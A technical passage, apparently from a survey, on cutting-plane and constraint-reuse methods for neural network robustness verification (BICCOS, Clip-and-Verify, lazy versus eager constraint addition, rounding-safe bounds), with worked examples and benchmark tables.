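Recomputing constraints would fix this, but the verifier would first have to compute the narrower ranges, which takes time. *Clip-and-Verify* gives the example of a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, where propagating bounds through the network again can take 10 seconds per case. Existing implementations therefore compute the ranges of internal neurons once, at the start, and keep them for the whole search. As long as the ranges stay fixed, recomputing a constraint from them gives the same constraint, so reuse loses nothing. If the verifier narrows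 the ranges, it can keep the old constraints, which are still valid, and recompute only those for neurons whose range has shrunk a lot.

### How BICCOS learns from finished cases

Branch and bound normally discards a case once it has proved it. BICCOS, the method from *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, turns the finished case into a constraint for the cases that are still open. Let P be the set of neurons that the case fixed as active and N the set it fixed as inactive. With the on-off variable z equal to 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one, the constraint is

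Σ zᵢ (over P) − Σ zᵢ (over N) ≤ |P| − 1.

The left side reaches |P| only if every neuron in P is active and every neuron in N is inactive, so the constraint forbids only that combination of states.

Suppose the property in the three-neuron example is y₁ + y₂ ≤ 2. The triangles give a bound of 3, so the verifier starts to split. It fixes the third neuron as active, then the first, then the second. The bound stays at 3 after the first two splits and falls to 2 after the last one, because the sum is now (u + v) + (u − v) = 2u. This proves the case, and the new constraint is

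z₁ + z₂ + z₃ ≤ 2.

In a new search, this constraint would lower the maximum from 3 to 8/3 before any splitting. Since y₁ ≤ 2z₁, y₂ ≤ 2z₂ and u ≤ y₃ ≤ z₃, the constraint implies y₁ + y₂ ≤ 4 − 2u. Combining this with the triangles' bound of 2 + u gives 8/3.

However, the constraint does not help the search that produced it. Three cases remain open: one with the third neuron inactive, one with the third active and the first inactive, and one with only the second inactive. Each case already sets one of the z variables to 0, so the sum cannot exceed 2. The same is true in any search tree, because every other case has the opposite state for at least one of the neurons fixed in the case that produced the constraint.

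BICCOS gets around this by removing neurons that the proof did not need. If the first two neurons are active, the sum is 2u whatever the third one does, so the constraint can be shortened to

z₁ + z₂ ≤ 1.

Now y₁ + y₂ ≤ 2(z₁ + z₂) ≤ 2, which proves the property in all three open cases at once. These cases would have been easy to prove separately, but in a larger network each could have led to thousands of further cases.

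### Choosing which neurons to remove

To shorten a constraint, BICCOS:

1. gives each fixed neuron an influence score, which is the improvement in the bound when the search fixed that neuron;
2. keeps every neuron whose split has a positive multiplier, and drops low-scoring neurons from the rest;
3. computes the bound again with only the remaining neurons fixed;
4. adds the shorter constraint if that bound still proves the property.

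The experiments used a 50% cutoff for the scores and made only one attempt per case, during the first 40 iterations of branch and bound. BICCOS also merges constraints where possible. For example, z₁ + z₂ ≤ 1 and z₁ − z₂ ≤ 0 together mean that the first neuron cannot be active, so z₁ ≤ 0 can replace both.

The small example shows why step 3 is necessary. The first and third neurons both have a score of 0 because the bound did not change when the verifier fixed them, so only the second neuron has a nonzero score. But the proof also needs the first neuron, because without it the bound goes back to 3.

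The multipliers do not show this either. The multiplier for an active neuron belongs to the condition x₁ ≥ 0, but the proof instead uses the exact equation y₁ = x₁, which replaced the triangle when the verifier fixed the neuron. Zhou and colleagues likewise warn that a neuron with a zero multiplier may still matter.

Constraints with fewer neurons exclude more combinations, so BICCOS searches the tree level by level to find proved cases with few splits. It can also begin by growing several trees with different splits and sharing constraints among them, because a constraint that is useless in its own tree may help in another. After a short time, BICCOS keeps only the tree it has expanded most often.

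### Why these constraints do not describe the network

The network can violate the constraint z₁ + z₂ ≤ 1. At u = 1, v = 0, both neurons are active and output 1. The constraint can safely exclude this case because the outputs sum to 2, which the property allows. Any counterexample would still satisfy the constraint, so the verifier's verdict remains correct.

However, the bound is no longer a bound on the network's true maximum. The verifier could also prove the cases in which only the first or only the second neuron is fixed as inactive, which would add z₁ ≥ 1 and z₂ ≥ 1, respectively. No values satisfy all three constraints, so the linear program would have no solution. The network would still have outputs, but none of them would be a counterexample.

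The verifier can therefore reuse such constraints in every case for the same property, but not for another wrong class, because a combination of states that is safe for one class may be unsafe for another. These constraints also fail the earlier test for user cuts, since adding them can change the exact maximum.

A constraint of the same form can also be true of the network. If u + v and u − v are both positive, then u is too, so z₁ + z₂ − z₃ ≤ 1 holds for every objective. A verifier that reuses constraints should keep the two types separate.

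Satisfiability solvers also learn from failed combinations. They treat each ReLU as a true-or-false variable, so the constraints they learn can rule out later combinations but do not directly tighten a linear program. BICCOS's inequalities can tighten the bound even before the search has split any of the neurons involved.

### What BICCOS gained

Zhou and colleagues compared BICCOS with β-CROWN, which adds no cuts, and with GCP-CROWN using cuts from CPLEX. The table shows the percentage of properties proved. The basic version of BICCOS uses inferred constraints and shortens them. The automatic version can also add CPLEX's cuts and search several trees, depending on the problem's size.

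| Benchmark | β-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | BICCOS, basic | BICCOS, automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST CNN-A-Adv | 71.0 | 70.5 | 76.5 | 75.5 |
| CIFAR CNN-A-Adv | 45.5 | 48.5 | 47.5 | 49.0 |
| CIFAR CNN-B-Adv | 47.5 | 49.0 | 52.0 | 54.5 |
| oval22 | 66.7 | 83.3 | 73.3 | 86.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.5 | 59.5 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| TinyImageNet | 67.5 | 67.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 |

The last two benchmarks use networks with millions of parameters. CPLEX could not solve even the first linear program for them within 200 seconds, so it supplied no cuts, while BICCOS inferred about 130 constraints per problem. On the smaller oval22 networks, CPLEX's cuts helped more than the inferred ones, and using both worked best.

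The effect on the number of cases varied widely. On CIFAR CNN-A-Adv, the basic version reduced the average from about 63,800 to 18,600 with only 169 constraints. The average barely changed on TinyImageNet (907 against 903), and it rose from about 1,600 to 26,600 on the CNN-A-Mix-4 network. Because the averages cover solved problems, part of that rise may come from harder problems that only BICCOS could solve.

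Compared with the basic version, searching several trees increased the percentage proved on two of ten benchmarks and reduced it on four. (The paper's text gives its result on CNN-B-Adv as 54.5%, but the table gives 52.5%, and the higher figure is the automatic version's.) Every version tested used shortening, so the experiments do not show how much it contributes. On hard problems, shortening took 3 to 20 seconds in total, which matters if the time limit is short.

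### Bounding every neuron in turn

A verifier can also reuse constraints when it computes the ranges of internal neurons, where the region stays the same but the objective changes. OptC2V does this for every neuron. In the 6×100 network, the ranges in the first hidden layer follow directly from the pixel limits. The other 400 hidden neurons each need an upper and a lower bound, which makes 800 objectives. OptC2V solves up to four linear programs for each objective, so it may solve 3,200 before it reaches the output.

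Tjandraatmadja and colleagues discard the added constraints after computing each bound, but keeping them would also give valid bounds. OptC2V works forwards through the network, so the ranges of earlier neurons are already final, and a constraint on one of those neurons is just as tight for the next objective.

It is harder to predict whether keeping a constraint will help. In the three-neuron example, keeping candidate A after bounding y₁ + y₂ would save a round when bounding y₁ − y₃, but would only enlarge the program when bounding y₁ alone.

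Keeping every constraint would quickly become impractical. To bound the 100 neurons in the last hidden layer, OptC2V can add up to three constraints for each of 400 earlier neurons, for each of 200 objectives, or up to 240,000 in total. The verifier could store them outside the linear program and add only violated ones, but for multi-input constraints, searching a large shared pool is slower than using the sorting rule. Scanning the pool might take tens of millions of multiplications, while the sorting rule has to process only about 108,000 neuron inputs to find the most violated constraint for each of the 400 neurons, including constraints that no earlier objective needed.

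Sharing a small set of constraints could still be worthwhile. The verifier might start each new program with the constraints that had positive multipliers for the previous neuron, then apply the sorting rule. The previous solution would still be feasible, so the solver could start from it. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues deliberately kept their implementation simple and did not test this. The case for sharing is stronger with multi-neuron constraints, because computing a hull takes much longer than scanning its faces, and the same hull can be reused for every objective.

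### Reusing constraints to narrow ranges

In the earlier example, *Clip-and-Verify* used a linear bound on the objective to shrink the input region. Like BICCOS's constraints, this bound discards inputs already known to be safe. The verifier also gets constraints from splits. During the initial pass, it stores linear bounds on each unstable neuron in terms of the network's inputs, and when the search later fixes that neuron, the stored bound becomes a constraint on the inputs.

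Relaxed clipping, the simpler of the two clipping methods, shrinks the box of allowed inputs and evaluates the stored bounds over the smaller box. This takes 0.3 seconds on the network where a full pass took 10 seconds per case.

Relaxed clipping can remove more of the input box after a split than before it. Suppose the objective is at most u + v, with both inputs between −1 and 1. The property can fail only where u + v ≥ 0, but this constraint does not shrink the box, since either input can still be −1 if the other is 1. After a split at u = 0, the constraint requires v ≥ 0 in the case with u ≤ 0, which removes half of that case's box. *Clip-and-Verify* therefore splits first and reuses the constraint in both new cases.

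Complete clipping applies the constraints to each neuron's range directly. Suppose a neuron has input 2u + v and an earlier split requires u + v ≤ 0. The box does not shrink, so relaxed clipping leaves the neuron's upper limit at 3. Complete clipping gives the constraint a multiplier β ≥ 0 and maximises 2u + v − β(u + v) over the box, which gives

|2 − β| + |1 − β|.

Any β between 1 and 2 gives the lowest value, 1, which is the exact maximum under the constraint. With more inputs, the verifier sorts the points where a coefficient changes sign, as in the knapsack calculation for multi-input constraints. With several constraints, it adjusts one multiplier at a time. On a GPU, this took 0.0028 seconds per round, compared with 2.47 seconds for Gurobi with a limit of ten simplex iterations.

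The next table shows the number of cases, in millions, and the total time on three VNN-COMP benchmarks where the verifier splits the input region. The times without clipping may have been measured on the competition's hardware.

| Benchmark | No clipping | Relaxed | Relaxed, after splitting | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc | 142.3 (115 s) | 92.4 (99 s) | 66.4 (98 s) | 5.3 (84 s) |
| acasxu | 7.2 (281 s) | 3.1 (151 s) | 2.6 (150 s) | 1.5 (169 s) |
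| nn4sys | 4.4 (1,581 s) | 2.7 (1,194 s) | 2.3 (1,166 s) | 2.1 (2,846 s) |

Complete clipping always needed the fewest cases, but it was the fastest method only on lsnc. On nn4sys, it took more than twice as long as relaxed clipping and saved few additional cases. For large networks, *Clip-and-Verify* applies complete clipping only to the neurons with the highest branching scores. On one very hard drone-control task, complete clipping finished in about 29 hours, while the versions with relaxed clipping and no clipping both reached the three-day limit.

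When the search splits neurons instead of inputs, clipping also adds to what BICCOS achieves:

| Properties proved | oval22 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-CROWN | 20 | 119 | 135 |
| BICCOS | 25 | 121 | 138 |
| β-CROWN with clipping | 22 | 126 | 140 |
| BICCOS with clipping | 27 | 131 | 144 |

On the two larger benchmarks, clipping alone helped more than BICCOS alone. BICCOS gained two and three properties over β-CROWN in these tests, compared with six and five in its original paper.

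### Pairs of neurons in binarized networks

Binarized networks have weights of −1, 0 or 1, and each hidden neuron outputs one of two values, so researchers often verify them with exact integer programs. In *Neuron Pairs in Binarized Neural Networks Robustness Verification via Integer Linear Programming*, Lubczyk and Neto (2024) generate constraints from the hulls of pairs of neurons. They propose one method based on disjunctive programming, the theory behind Balas's cut-generating program, and another that uses known families of faces. Their preliminary experiments test only the second.

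Kim and Luedtke (2025), in *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem*, report that these pair constraints gave somewhat better linear programming bounds than earlier single-neuron constraints. The better bounds probably did not make the problems easier to solve, although this relies on reading a "not" into a sentence that seems to be missing one.

Kim and Luedtke use simpler constraints on pairs of neurons, each of which forbids one of the four combinations of states. These have the same form as BICCOS's constraints on two neurons, such as z₁ + z₂ ≤ 1, but they forbid only combinations that the network can never produce. They are therefore valid for every wrong class and every case.

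To check a candidate, the verifier assumes that one neuron is in its forbidden state and maximises or minimises the other's input over an approximation of the preceding layer's possible outputs. If the second neuron cannot reach its forbidden state, the constraint is valid. Each check requires a small integer program covering one layer. The verifier then uses the valid constraint to describe that layer more precisely when it checks candidates in the next one.

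A layer of 100 undecided neurons has 19,800 candidate pair constraints, so the verifier avoids checking them all. It keeps a list of neuron outputs found in earlier calculations and skips any candidate that one of them violates. It also checks the most promising candidates first and stops after 100 failures in a row. The verifier generates pair constraints only if fixing individual neurons and processing the first node of the integer program have not settled the problem.

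Kim and Luedtke compared this method with a lazy loop for single-neuron constraints on 445 problems, using MNIST networks with two to four hidden layers and a one-hour time limit. The times and numbers of cases are shifted geometric means, a type of average that reduces the influence of very large values.

| Method | Problems solved | Time | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integer program alone | 376 | 211.7 s | 9,228 |
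| With lazy single-neuron constraints | 370 | 258.9 s | 9,501 |
| With fixed neurons | 388 | 40.6 s | 78 |
| With fixed neurons and pair constraints | 431 | 25.5 s | 7.3 |

The lazy loop made verification slower because its constraints barely changed the bound. On the largest network, the average gap between the linear programming bound and the best solution found was 180.2% both with and without them, on the paper's scale. Fixing neurons reduced the gap to 109.2%, and adding pair constraints reduced it to 13.8%. The single-neuron constraints allow any combination of outputs from the preceding layer, whereas the pair constraints carry information forward from the images being verified. Better separation could not have fixed the problem, which was the choice of candidate pool.

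Kim and Luedtke also suggest, as future work, sharing information between related problems, such as tests of the same image with different values of ε. A pair constraint proved for a large ε holds for every smaller ε, because the smaller set of images lies inside the larger one. If a real image in the smaller set violates a candidate constraint, the verifier can skip that candidate for every larger ε.

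## When lazy addition saves time and keeps the bound

Lazy addition replaces one large solve with several smaller ones, so the time it saves depends on how many it needs. Let G be the time to generate the candidate pool. Then

eager time = G + time to solve the full program

lazy time = G + Σ (time to solve the restricted program + time to search the pool),

where the sum runs over the rounds. G is the same in both if the pool is a stored list, as with PRIMA's constraints. Multi-input constraints need no list, so for them G drops out of the lazy time. It also drops out if the triangle program settles the property by itself, provided that the verifier waits for this result before computing any hulls.

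### A break-even calculation

Suppose that generating the pool takes 10 seconds and solving the full program takes 40, so eager addition takes 50 seconds. Suppose also that the triangle program takes 2 seconds, each batch of added constraints makes the next solve 1 second longer, and scanning the pool takes milliseconds, which we can ignore. Then n solves take 2 + 3 + … + (n + 1) = n(n + 3)/2 seconds.

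| Lazy solves | Solving time | Total with generation | Eager total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14 s | 24 s | 50 s |
| 7 | 35 s | 45 s | 50 s |
| 8 | 44 s | 54 s | 50 s |
| 12 | 90 s | 100 s | 50 s |

Lazy addition is faster with up to seven solves and slower with eight or more. The break-even point is much higher if dual simplex can restart efficiently from the previous basis. If every solve after the first takes 1 second, the lazy verifier can do 38 solves and still finish before the eager one.

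Lazy addition can be slower overall when there are several objectives, even if it is faster for one. An eager verifier solves the full program for the first wrong class of an MNIST image, then changes only the objective for each later class. The old solution stays feasible, so the solver can start from it. If the first class takes 50 seconds and each of the other eight takes 5, the eager total is 90 seconds. Suppose the lazy verifier needs four solves and 24 seconds for the first class. It keeps the constraints it has added, but each later class still needs three solves of 4 seconds, or 96 seconds for all eight. Its total is 120 seconds, although it was about twice as fast for the first class.

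### What PRIMA's timings show

To measure how much the size of the program matters, Müller and colleagues ran PRIMA on 100 images with the 5×100 network, once with exact hulls and once with its own approximate ones. The approximate hulls had 72% fewer constraints per group and made the final solve eight times faster, and PRIMA verified the same 28 images with both. The total time per image fell from 133.3 to 15.5 seconds, although much of that saving came from computing the hulls faster. When PRIMA also used linear programs to tighten the neurons' ranges, the approximate hulls cut the total from 313.0 to 99.8 seconds.

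The solving time fell by more than the number of constraints did, so removing more constraints might save a lot of time. But both versions of PRIMA added their constraints eagerly. The experiment therefore shows that smaller programs are faster to solve, which lazy addition requires, but it does not test whether several small solves take less time than one large one.

The timings also show how much time lazy addition could save at most. Generating multi-neuron constraints took about half of PRIMA's time on the 5×100 network, so a lazy verifier that generated the same pool could be at most twice as fast, even if solving took no time. On the CIFAR-10 ConvSmall network, generation took only 7% of the time, so the verifier could be up to 14 times as fast. The real speedups would be smaller, because the verifier would still have to compute the octahedra.

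On the 5×100 network, a lazy verifier would have little time for extra rounds. Constraint generation takes about half of the 15.5 seconds, which leaves about 8 seconds for everything else. A run with triangles alone takes 2.6 seconds per image, so three solves of that length would use up the remaining time unless restarting made the later ones much faster.

The loop could not stop early on most images either. The network classifies 99 of the 100 images correctly, and PRIMA's full pool leaves 71 of those unproved. For each of these 71, at least one wrong class has a full bound above zero, so the loop must continue until it finds no violations, finds a counterexample or gives up. Solving the triangle program before generating any further constraints would not help much. Triangles prove 21 of the 100 images, but DeepPoly, which PRIMA tries first, already proves about 16% of the first 1,000.

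Lazy addition looks more promising for larger networks, because solving the linear program is the main bottleneck in verifying them. Müller and colleagues compared PRIMA, whose solver runs on a CPU, with β-CROWN, which runs entirely on a GPU, on 100 images for each of two CIFAR-10 networks. On the smaller network, PRIMA verified 57 images in an average of 53 seconds, while β-CROWN verified 43 in an average of 209 seconds. On the larger one, PRIMA verified 43 in an average of 260 seconds and β-CROWN verified 46 in an average of 234.

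### The closest tests of lazy against eager addition

No published experiment appears to compare lazy and eager addition on the same pool of multi-neuron constraints. The closest comparison, in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (Bastani et al., 2016), uses much simpler constraints. The paper estimates how far an image is from the nearest misclassified one. Its method searches only the region where every ReLU stays active or inactive as it was for the original image. The network is linear there, and one sign constraint per neuron describes the region exactly.

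The linear program starts with only the equations. After each solve, the method adds every sign constraint that the solution violates, and it stops when the solution violates none. On LeNet, a small convolutional network for MNIST, this took about 1.5 seconds per image, compared with more than two minutes when the program included all the constraints from the start. The final answer is the same, for the reason given earlier in the discussion of the basic loop.

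This is a speedup of at least 80 times, but multi-neuron constraints would probably gain less. Many sign constraints may be redundant; in the paper's small illustration, six of the eight do not affect the region. A verifier that adds multi-neuron constraints also has to keep the triangles from the start, so its first program is larger. The paper's method searches only part of the allowed inputs, so it can find misclassified images but cannot prove that there are none. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019), a survey with its own code, implements both lazy and eager versions of this program.

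*Global Performance Guarantees for Neural Network Models of AC Power Flow* (2022) also adds joint constraints lazily from a large pool, but it uses semidefinite programming, which optimises over a matrix as well as ordinary variables. It bounds the errors of networks that predict voltages and currents in a power grid. Its candidates are products of pairs of linear constraints. These products are valid constraints because the product of two non-negative quantities is also non-negative. In one example, 398 constraints give 158,404 products, counting each pair in both orders. The verifier added the eight most violated products in each of four rounds, and these 32 constraints made about 2,500 others hold as well.

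The number of constraints added per round was chosen by trial and error. Adding more would have included many that the first few had already made redundant, while adding fewer would have required more rounds. In the main tests, the verifier added 150 to 350 constraints in each of ten rounds, and the later rounds were considerably slower. Lazy addition usually gave tighter bounds than running Gurobi on the exact problem for the same amount of time, but in one case Gurobi found the exact answer almost 100 times faster. The paper does not compare lazy with eager addition, because the full program would be too large to solve in a reasonable time.

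For multi-input constraints, *Partition-based formulations for mixed-integer optimization of trained ReLU neural networks* shows how quickly eager addition becomes impractical. It divides each neuron's inputs into N groups and treats the weighted sum of each group as a single input, which reduces the number of constraints to 2ᴺ per neuron. The same relaxation can also be written with N extra variables per neuron and far fewer constraints. The table shows how many of 100 problems Gurobi solved within an hour with each version.

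| Groups per neuron | All constraints added | Extra variables instead |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41 | 59 |
| 5 | 7 | 45 |
| 10 | 0 | 31 |
| 20 | could not generate | 22 |

Adding only violated constraints did not reliably help either. During branch and bound, it improved performance only when the solver did it rarely, if at all. Adding the most violated constraint for each neuron before the search had mixed effects when the task was to find the most damaging change to an image. It increased the number of problems solved from 68 to 91 on one MNIST network but reduced it from 62 to 45 on a CIFAR-10 network. On eight sets of verification problems, it reduced the total solved from 451 to 405, with no improvement on any set. On one of these sets, the average time rose from 66.5 to 599.4 seconds.

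These experiments used an exact solver, which has to process the added constraints in every case it examines. A verifier that solves a single linear program avoids this repeated processing but still needs a suitable pool.

### When to expect a saving

Lazy addition should work best when solving takes much longer than generating constraints, the proof needs only a small part of the pool, and there are few objectives. It also helps if the bound falls below zero after a few rounds.

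A developer can check most of this before writing a lazy verifier. They can run the eager version on a few images to measure how much of the time goes to solving, then use the multipliers in its final solutions to see which constraints the proofs used. If only 300 of 16,000 multi-neuron constraints have positive multipliers, a lazy verifier could leave out most of them. However, this check does not show how many rounds the loop would need to find those 300, or how many useless constraints it would add along the way.

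### Signs that the loop is failing

The most common sign of trouble is probably a series of rounds that each lower the bound only slightly. Suppose the last three gains were 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, and the bound is still 0.5 above zero. If the gains keep halving, all the remaining rounds together will lower the bound by only another 0.1, so branching is probably a better use of the time. This is only an estimate, since a later round may add a constraint that helps much more.

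If the solution keeps moving but the bound does not change, the program probably has many equally good solutions. With the earlier objective y₁ + y₂, the solver moved from v = 1 to v = −1, and the bound stayed at 3 until the program included both y₁ ≤ 1 + v and y₂ ≤ 1 − v. Choosing a solution in the middle of the optimal set can avoid the wasted round. At u = 1 and v = 0, the triangles allow y₁ = y₂ = 1.5, which violates both constraints by 0.5, so the verifier can add both at once and the bound falls to 2. Interior-point solvers tend to return such central solutions, but they are harder to restart than dual simplex after constraints are added.

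Sometimes the solves are fast but the total time hardly improves, because generating constraints takes up most of it. To save time, the verifier then has to generate fewer constraints, for example by choosing neuron groups in advance, as in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*. If each new objective needs as many rounds as the first, the constraints added for earlier objectives are not helping, and an eager program, which includes all the constraints from the start, may be faster.

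Stopping early can also leave a true property unproved, so the verifier should record why the loop ended. More rounds may help if the loop reached a limit on time or rounds while candidate constraints were still violated, but they cannot help if an exact search found no violations.

### Protecting the proof from rounding errors

A solver's reported bound can be slightly too low because its multipliers are rounded. In an exact proof, the constraints weighted by these multipliers add up to the objective, but rounding leaves a small remainder, and ignoring it can produce a false proof.

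In the three-neuron example, the exact proof of y₁ + y₂ ≤ 2 gives candidate A a multiplier of 1/2 and the limit u ≤ 1 a multiplier of 1. Suppose the solver returns 0.499 for A (an exaggerated error). The weighted limits then add up to 0.998 + 1 = 1.998, below the true maximum of 2. A verifier that used this number as an upper bound would wrongly conclude that y₁ + y₂ never exceeds 1.999.

To correct the bound, the verifier sets any negative multipliers to zero and computes the remainder

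r = c − Σ λᵢaᵢ.

For every true behaviour t,

c·t = Σ λᵢ(aᵢ·t) + r·t ≤ Σ λᵢbᵢ + max r·t,

where the maximum is over the box given by the variables' separate ranges. This is the same bound that a dual solver gets from the Lagrangian. In the example, the remainder is 0.002y₁ + 0.002y₂ − 0.002u. Its largest value is 0.01, at y₁ = y₂ = 2 and u = −1, so the safe bound is 1.998 + 0.01 = 2.008. This is slightly loose but valid.

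The correction takes only one pass over the nonzero coefficients. To be safe, it must round every step upwards or use exact fractions. The verifier should use the corrected bound to decide the property. If that bound is above zero, the verifier should not report a proof, even if the solver's bound is below zero.

The correction cannot repair a constraint that rounding has already made invalid, so the verifier still has to loosen each limit slightly, as described earlier, and round the neurons' ranges outwards. One useful warning sign is a bound lower than the objective value the network reaches on some allowed input.

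Numerical problems arise in practice. The power-flow verifier needed its solver's tolerances loosened to 10⁻⁶ and still failed to converge in several tests. Its network weights differ in size by orders of magnitude, and multiplying constraints together makes the differences larger. Müller and colleagues report that the public version of β-CROWN had soundness problems on some of their benchmark networks, but they do not give the cause.

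### Tightening bounds without a large pool

Some verifiers, including the version of the partition method with extra variables, avoid the choice between lazy and eager addition by building the extra precision into the relaxation. On the eight sets of verification problems where added constraints reduced the number solved from 451 to 405, dividing each neuron's inputs into two groups raised it to 552. Using four groups gave the tightest relaxation but not the fastest verification, and it solved fewer problems than two groups on most sets.

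A verifier can also construct each constraint as needed. *A Sequential Framework Towards an Exact SDP Verification of Neural Networks* (2020) applies the cut-generating linear program described earlier to a semidefinite relaxation. Any cut that program finds is guaranteed to reduce the relaxation's gap, whereas adding a violated constraint to a linear program may not, as the example with v = 1 and v = −1 showed.

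The newest approach describes how the neurons' inputs depend on each other without listing constraints on groups. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) considers ℓ₂ perturbations, which limit the Euclidean length of the whole change to an image instead of limiting each pixel separately. The allowed images form a ball, and enclosing it in a box loses a lot of precision because, in n dimensions, the box's corners are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. For an MNIST image, which has 784 pixels, they are 28 times as far.

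An earlier verifier, SDP-CROWN, encloses the possible inputs of each layer's neurons in an ellipsoid whose axes line up with the neurons. A layer's weights usually rotate the ellipsoid, so the axis-aligned enclosure can become much too wide in some directions. The new method also keeps the affine image, the exact set produced by applying the layer's weights to the region from the previous layer. In the toy network, the joint constraint depended on the affine image of the input square being the diamond |x₁| + |x₂| ≤ 2.

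Using the affine image exactly would require solving a large semidefinite program at every step. Chiu and colleagues replace the difficult part with a stricter condition that compares each diagonal entry of a matrix with the other entries in its row. This loses some precision, but the bound stays valid and a GPU can check the condition quickly.

The table shows the percentage of images proved robust and the average time for five networks that had no special training to limit their sensitivity. BICCOS and the version labelled "with branching" both use branch and bound, with a limit of 150 seconds per problem. The attack column gives an upper limit on the percentage that any verifier could prove.

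| Network | Attack limit | SDP-CROWN | Affine image | Affine image with branching | BICCOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST CNN-small, normal training | 98% | 42% (8.4 s) | 69% (10.1 s) | 86.5% (26.7 s) | 30.5% (112.0 s) |
| MNIST CNN-small, adversarial training | 98.5% | 33% (7.8 s) | 90.5% (4.4 s) | 96.5% (7.0 s) | 3.5% (147.0 s) |
| CIFAR CNN-small, normal training | 75.5% | 34.5% (7.4 s) | 51.5% (21.1 s) | 61.5% (40.3 s) | 25% (103.9 s) |
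| CIFAR CNN-A-Adv | 63.5% | 9% (8.0 s) | 39.5% (24.6 s) | 49% (49.1 s) | 13.5% (122.8 s) |
| CIFAR CNN-A-Adv4 | 53% | 14.5% (7.3 s) | 37.5% (20.9 s) | 42% (43.0 s) | 13.5% (116.4 s) |

Even without branching, the affine-image method proved more than BICCOS on all five networks in less than a quarter of the time. Part of its gain over SDP-CROWN comes from letting the solver choose the slopes of the linear bounds freely, which tightened the bounds even without the affine image.

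The comparison favours methods designed for ℓ₂ perturbations. Chiu and colleagues leave out GCP-CROWN because its cut generator does not produce proper cuts for these perturbations, and they do not test PRIMA. Their method extends to per-pixel limits, but their main experiments do not cover that case. Most other results in this field use per-pixel limits, under which the allowed images already form a box and the √n loss does not arise at the input. For these limits, *Clip-and-Verify* is better evidence for doing without a pool, because it proved more properties than BICCOS on the two larger benchmarks when added to β-CROWN.
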